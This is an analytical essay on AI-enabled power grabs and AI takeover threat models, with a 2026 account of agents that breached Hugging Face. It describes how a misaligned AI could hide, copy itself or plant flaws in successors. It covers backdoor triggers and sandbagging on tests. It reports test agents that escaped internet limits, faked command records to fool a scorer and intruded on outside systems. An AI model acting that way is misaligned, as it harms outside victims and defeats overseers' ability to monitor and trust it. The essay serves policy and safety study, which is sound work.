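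Anyone trying to give a leading AI model a secret loyalty would struggle today. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that hundreds of people help to build such a model and might notice the change and report it. Once AI systems do the research, those people may no longer be there. Davidson also considers secret loyalties technically more plausible than scheming, in which an AI develops hidden aims by accident, because a person who wants a secret loyalty can devote a great deal of effort to installing and disguising it. This is a good argument about technical difficulty, but it doesn't settle which is more likely to happen, because a secret loyalty also requires someone who wants one and has enough control over the company to get it.

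If Davidson is right, advanced AI would also help human power-seekers hide their acts. The important difference would then be between people who control very capable AI systems and people who don't, rather than between AIs and humans. The two dangers can combine. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup using AI systems he didn't know were misaligned, and that those systems might later take power from him.

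### Power grabs that need no secrecy

Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan published their laws and held their votes in public, and each stayed in power for more than a decade. This is evidence against the claim that power grabs are hard to stop because they are hidden.

Publicity can even help a plotter who is bluffing about the army's support. Davidson describes a common tactic in which the plotter gathers the senior officers, tells them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and waits to see whether anyone objects.

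Elected leaders act in public because they need votes, legal cover and obedient officials. A misaligned AI might need none of these, and it could copy itself to another company's computers or leave a flaw in its successor's software without creating any public record. Cases like Hungary show that visibility is not enough to stop a power grab, but not how much harder the same power grab would have been to stop if it had been hidden.

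Forethought's report suggests that AI could also make open power grabs harder to stop. Even dictators depend on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. A ruler would no longer depend on them if AI systems that answered only to him did their jobs. Forethought calls this singular loyalty, and it can be entirely public.

In one of the report's invented scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first and carry out only minimal legal checks. Many people see the plan and interpret it correctly. The media protest and officials resign, but the courts let the plan go ahead. Mass resignations might force a president to retreat in an ordinary government, but this president can fill the vacancies with AI systems.

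Automated soldiers would matter even more. A human colonel's obedience depends partly on what she expects other units to do, but a robot that follows the president's orders does so regardless. Davidson told AXRP that controlling 10 percent of an automated army could be enough if its designers had made the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He also recalls that in Ghana, soldiers who had taken power handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied. If AI systems could replace the people who refused to cooperate, dissatisfaction would put much less pressure on a ruler.

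To guard against these dangers, Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that the systems alert outsiders when somebody asks for such help. It also proposes that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy their systems from several independent suppliers.

Requiring AIs to obey the law would work much better against self-coups than against aggrandizement. A law-abiding robot would probably have refused Yoon's order to drag legislators out of the National Assembly. But Orbán's government changed the law first, so a law-abiding AI clerk would have processed the early retirement of Hungary's judges until a court ruled against the policy.

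Forethought accepts that some legal acts help leaders take power, and it proposes a further rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Somebody then has to decide whether a particular court reform is partisan, a question Hungarians and Poles argued about for years. Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some leaders would attempt it only if they came across an easy opportunity.

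### Losing control with nothing to uncover

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued that people could lose control of their societies even if no leader and no AI set out to take power. In this process, which they called gradual disempowerment, AI systems would only have to become better alternatives to people in one role after another. It would not require a sudden jump in what AI can do or any coordinated bid for power.

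*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the process in three parts. In the economy, companies replace workers with AI, and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, governments come to rely on AI to run the state, which may be efficient but gives citizens few ways to influence government. Each change makes the others easier, until institutions no longer serve human interests and people cannot reverse the process.

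David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained to Wilbin why citizens would lose their influence. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies, he argued, so competition favoured democracy. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A state that relies on machines for production and defence has less reason to keep its citizens content. Forethought similarly compares such a state to resource-rich countries, whose governments may become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their people.

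Suppose a government collects 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses 40 percent of its income. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and only 10 percent comes from wages, the same strike costs the government 5 percent of its income. The workers may be as angry and well organised as before, but they have lost most of their power to make the government give way.

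None of this has to be secret. Companies announce their layoffs, and ministries publish their contracts. Each step can have a good reason, as with aggrandizement, but here there may be no leader whose intentions people could uncover.

Elections might also continue. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi how this might happen in the United States. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whichever candidate offers the best state benefits. They go along with the arrangement because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The oligarchs act deliberately, so the scenario is partly about people taking power. But detection would do little to stop them, because voters accept the arrangement.

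*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the theory either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, so gradual disempowerment is a useful way to think about those two risks rather than a separate one. The argument depends heavily on what "misaligned" means. Suppose every AI system does what its owner wants, and every owner tells it to keep up with competitors. Each company may then remove people from its decisions because its rivals have done so, and together the owners may create an economy that none of them would have chosen. These systems are misaligned only if the word covers failing to protect humanity as a whole, as well as disobeying an owner. Even so, the paper could still be right that a few people would end up with most of the power.

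Jedlička objects that people would resist such a gradual loss of influence. He says Kulveit and his co-authors consider how one loss of influence leads to another, but leave out reactions that could slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. He also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

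Resistance did eventually appear in Poland and Hungary, which supports part of this objection. But it took eight years in Poland and sixteen in Hungary, and it succeeded through elections in which officials still counted the votes. Jedlička's examples come mostly from social theory and the history of technology, and they don't show when resistance to AI would begin or whether it would come in time.

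In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi writes that gradual disempowerment is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might take a handful of years. He also thinks it would remain a problem after researchers had solved alignment.

Hadshar thinks almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, but she does not think this guarantees that people will act together. They may depend on AI systems to tell them what is happening, because events move too fast to follow otherwise. People would probably keep using systems that were slightly biased, though they might abandon obviously unreliable ones. She also sees some hope in AI tools that could help large numbers of people coordinate much faster than they can now, but the same tools would help people planning a coup.

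### What better detection is worth

Concealment can be the main obstacle to stopping one power grab and a minor obstacle to stopping another. The invented figures below give the chance of success at each of the five steps, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. One column describes an elected leader who acts in public, and the other a misaligned AI that hides.

| Step | Leader: chance of success | Leader: chance of stopping him if this step were certain | AI: chance of success | AI: chance of stopping it if this step were certain |
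|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.95 | 4.5% | 0.2 | 21.6% |
| Interpretation | 0.5 | 8.6% | 0.8 | 5.4% |
| Willingness | 0.5 | 8.6% | 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Coordination | 0.3 | 14.3% | 0.5 | 8.6% |
| Capacity | 0.6 | 7.1% | 0.6 | 7.2% |
| All five | 4.3% | | 4.3% | |

Multiplying the five figures for each case gives about a 4 percent chance of stopping it. The AI is far better hidden but no harder to stop, because people who discover it are more likely to recognise the danger and act on it.

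Better detection would help much more against the AI than against the leader. Perfect detection would raise the chance of stopping the leader only from 4.3 to 4.5 percent, since people already know what he is doing. Doubling the chance of detecting the AI, from 0.2 to 0.4, would double the chance of stopping it, to 8.6 percent. Doubling the probability of any other step would have the same effect, but detection has the most room for improvement. That makes it the best step to improve in the AI's case, although another could be better if it were much easier to improve.

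So in this example, people are right to give priority to detecting the AI, even though concealment is not what makes power grabs in general hard to stop. But this depends on the high figures for interpretation and willingness. Suppose a popular president has AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, so that people are as unlikely to detect his plan as they were to detect the AI's, and as divided about it afterwards as they were about the leader's. The chance of stopping him falls to 0.9 percent, and perfect detection would raise it only to 4.5 percent.

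The timing of a discovery also matters, because an AI may be harder to defeat once it has copied itself to other computers. Suppose better monitoring raises the chance of detecting the AI from 0.2 to 0.4, but all the extra discoveries come after it has copied itself, when the chance of defeating it has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. The overall chance of stopping it then rises only from 4.3 to 5 percent.

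### Catching an AI and stopping it

Some people argue instead that an AI would be easier to catch than a human power-seeker. A developer can record everything its system writes, run it repeatedly and test it in invented situations. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the systems of the time weren't clever enough for sophisticated deception. Someone who could try a million different inputs would probably find a hidden agenda.

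He also described a weakness in such tests. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Some methods can find simple triggers like this one, but Davidson calls the contest between hiding triggers and finding them a cat-and-mouse game.

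Future systems might also deliberately do badly on tests to hide their abilities, and outside auditors might have less capable AI than the company they are checking. Davidson's judgement about the systems of 2025 is therefore weak evidence about later ones. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are a better guide to those later systems.

Even after a developer catches its system doing something wrong, people may disagree about why the system did it. A system that searches for weaknesses in a company's software could be preparing an attack or helping to repair them. An unauthorised act might come from a hidden aim, a badly written instruction or an ordinary mistake. Forethought warns that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, each of which may look innocent. The 0.8 figure for interpretation may therefore be too optimistic.

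People should be more willing to act against an AI caught seeking power than against a popular leader, because the AI has no party or loyal voters, though it does have users who depend on it. Suppose a hospital gains 10 a year from an AI system that would do 100 in damage if it turned out to be dangerous. If all the damage fell on the hospital, it would stop using the system once it thought the chance of danger was above 10 percent. If only 20 fell on the hospital and the rest on other people, it would keep the system until it thought the chance was 50 percent. An AI company that earns most of its income from the system has an even stronger reason to wait for more proof.

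An AI might also gain supporters. Jedlička lists emotional attachment among the forces that will shape how societies respond to AI, and Forethought expects that granting rights to AI systems could become very divisive. Companies that wanted to keep selling a system would then have allies who sincerely believed that shutting it down was wrong.

If only one company has the system, that company can withdraw it without asking anyone. Coordination is harder when several rivals have similar systems and all of them need to stop. Suppose every company would prefer a general pause, but each will pause only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that all the others will. A company that thinks its only rival is 85 percent likely to pause will pause. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them pause is only 52 percent, so the company carries on. If the rivals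 reason in the same way, nobody pauses.

Combining the companies into a single project would remove this problem, but Forethought warns that it would create others. There might be nobody outside the project who knew enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the project's own checks might rely on AI systems that already had such loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on a single supplier. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

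Better audits can also have drawbacks. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of a well-meaning company that secretly adds a way to deactivate its systems if a government uses them to seize power. An audit that found and removed this feature would make a coup by the company less likely but a coup by the government more likely.

The capacity to stop an AI depends on where it is running when people decide to act. A developer can turn off a model that exists only on its own computers. That is much harder if the model has spread to other computers or an army relies on it. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that works whatever the AI has learned. This could protect a country from weapons secretly loyal to their manufacturer, but not from a president who controlled the switch and was using weapons openly loyal to him to close the legislature.

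## What followed when AI misconduct was found in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI shut down one of its unreleased models after agents running on it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software as it goes. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case is some evidence of what people do when they catch an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

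### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI said in a technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents left messages for each other on an internal server and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they entered part of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained login credentials and copied a limited amount of internal data.

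Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose model it was. The commercial AI services it first tried to investigate with refused to analyse the attacker's commands, because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company finished its investigation with an openly available model on its own computers.

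OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI traced an alert about odd activity in its research network to its own agents. On 20 July it found that the credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, and it said so publicly the following day.

Two outside groups, the AI evaluation non-profit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, also studied the agents and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents noted in many of their written reasoning steps that the attack fell outside their task. Most joined anyway, though a few refused.

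Flaws in the test made many agents' tasks impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver, alongside the mistaken ideas about scoring. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, but they still needed weeks to work out the motive and described it slightly differently.

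The agents hid some of what they did. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR saw were small tests intended to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", though METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. Still, the agents did most of their planning in messages that OpenAI's staff could have read, so the case gives little support to the argument from concealment.

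No one showed that the agents wanted lasting power. Some collected credentials and access for the whole group to use, which would help with almost any aim, but investigators found they were aiming for a good test score. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents were misaligned, but people might respond quite differently to an AI trying to control a government.

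### How long discovery took

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the internal server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders repaired the server, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

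OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. One part of the company had detected the messages, but the company failed to interpret them correctly, and what one team knew did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

| What happened | When | When the developer understood it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
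| OpenAI's agents messaged each other and reached the internet | From May | After 19 July | August |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions in training | 20 September | Within days | By 25 September |

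Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the date of Anthropic's first incident, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) gives the September dates. The September case suggests that OpenAI had become quicker at noticing and reporting misconduct. But the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) reported that the company had also just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

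Anthropic found its three cases because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement. An outside tester had left internet access on by mistake, and the models were working on real systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press report on US Rep. Lieu's website, adds that Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst.

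One disclosure led to others, which is encouraging, but some of these cases might have stayed unknown if Hugging Face had been less alert. The record leaves out any incidents that developers missed or kept quiet about, and nobody knows how many there are. It may therefore make developers look more responsive than they are.

### What each developer did alone

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work on that family of models was shut down and had locked away the files needed to run them. It missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. OpenAI could take these steps without a vote, a court or a rival's agreement.

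OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, as did much of the work on a coming model, Astra, which OpenAI thought might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks.

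OpenAI also changed its rule for responding to alerts. In June, staff who saw the alert needed a reason to stop the test and did not find one. Under the new rule, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This works like a bright line, since staff don't have to judge the agent's motives before acting. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that estimate after using hindsight to improve its methods.

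Anthropic made similar choices. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August. In April, before any of the summer's disclosures, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. A rule like OpenAI's has the same weakness, because tired staff who see many false alarms may learn to dismiss warnings quickly.

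These pauses were real but short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September, about six weeks after identifying its agents as the attackers (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader halt, covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

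A company has its own good reasons to take such steps. An agent that attacks outsiders can also attack its developer, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator control of part of its research network. The developer bears the burden of the pause and gets most of the protection. In an industry-wide slowdown, by contrast, each company's restraint mostly benefits people outside it.

### Why Anthropic would not promise to pause alone

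Anthropic had faced that difficulty months before the summer's incidents. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

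This is a coordination problem like the one in Weingast's game, where a group that challenges the ruler alone is left worse off and changes nothing. A company that pauses alone loses ground while its rivals keep building the dangerous systems. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 4 and a continued race at 2. A company that races while the other pauses gets 3, and one that pauses while the other races gets 0. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so it should pause only if *p* is above two thirds. If both put *p* at one half, both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from a joint pause.

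A company that is far ahead can pause for a while and still be in front, so it loses less by pausing alone. If it gets 1.5 instead of 0 for doing so, it should pause whenever *p* is above one third, which includes one half. Anthropic's policy therefore makes sense for a company that does not trust its rivals to stop. But if every developer adopts the same policy and none is clearly ahead, nobody pauses. Because the policy is public, rivals also know not to expect Anthropic to pause in a close race, so they have less reason to pause themselves.

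The example assumes that each company prefers a joint pause to racing ahead while the other stops. If racing ahead alone were worth 5, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty could produce a joint pause. Which case applies to AI companies depends on how they weigh danger against profit, and their public statements aren't enough to determine it.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

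In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." As the think tank IFP describes it, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace AI systems' work on developing AI, through international coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, rather than an immediate stop. Because the letter was public, it also made their agreement common knowledge.

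On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

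Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps need partners, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so even an agreement among all the American companies might not satisfy him.

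Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within days and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". But he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). None of them promised to stop at any particular point if the others did.

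Critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of the response. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but a slowdown that froze the companies' current positions would also benefit Anthropic. An opposition party that warns of a power grab has a similar problem, because it would take office if people believed the warning.

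Outside evaluators could help with coordination as well as detection. If each company can trust a report that its rivals have paused, it has less reason to fear pausing alone. METR's work on the Hugging Face case shows how much such evaluators can depend on the companies they examine. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment and judged that no important information had been lost without explanation. But unlike a court or a prosecutor, METR needs an invitation, and it admitted that while drafting the report it had weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in.

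Governments were less enthusiastic than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. On 25 September the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The channel could help each side learn of an accident in the other's laboratories, but it does not oblige either to stop anything. The next day, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

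Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The main American rivals signed the same text in public, which may make later agreements easier, but its terms concern how each company supervises itself and set no conditions for a collective slowdown.

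*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for AI developers, describes four ways to organise a joint pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause under set conditions, accept a shared auditor whose findings would bind them all, or obey a law that requires a pause. All the pauses in 2026 were of the first, voluntary kind. The evaluators and the accord partly follow the shared-auditor model, but without the promise to stop when the auditor finds something dangerous.

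Five months without a binding limit is little evidence of whether one will come. EU governments took more than four years after the European Parliament's vote on Hungary to suspend any of the country's funds, even though they already had treaties, a court and regular meetings. There may be less time to act on AI. Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

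In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi counts at least five elements that Amodei wants in any effective law, and notes that Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on stricter rules. But thezvi finds Anthropic's standards still badly inadequate, and argues that rivals copy both its safety practices and its rush towards more powerful systems.
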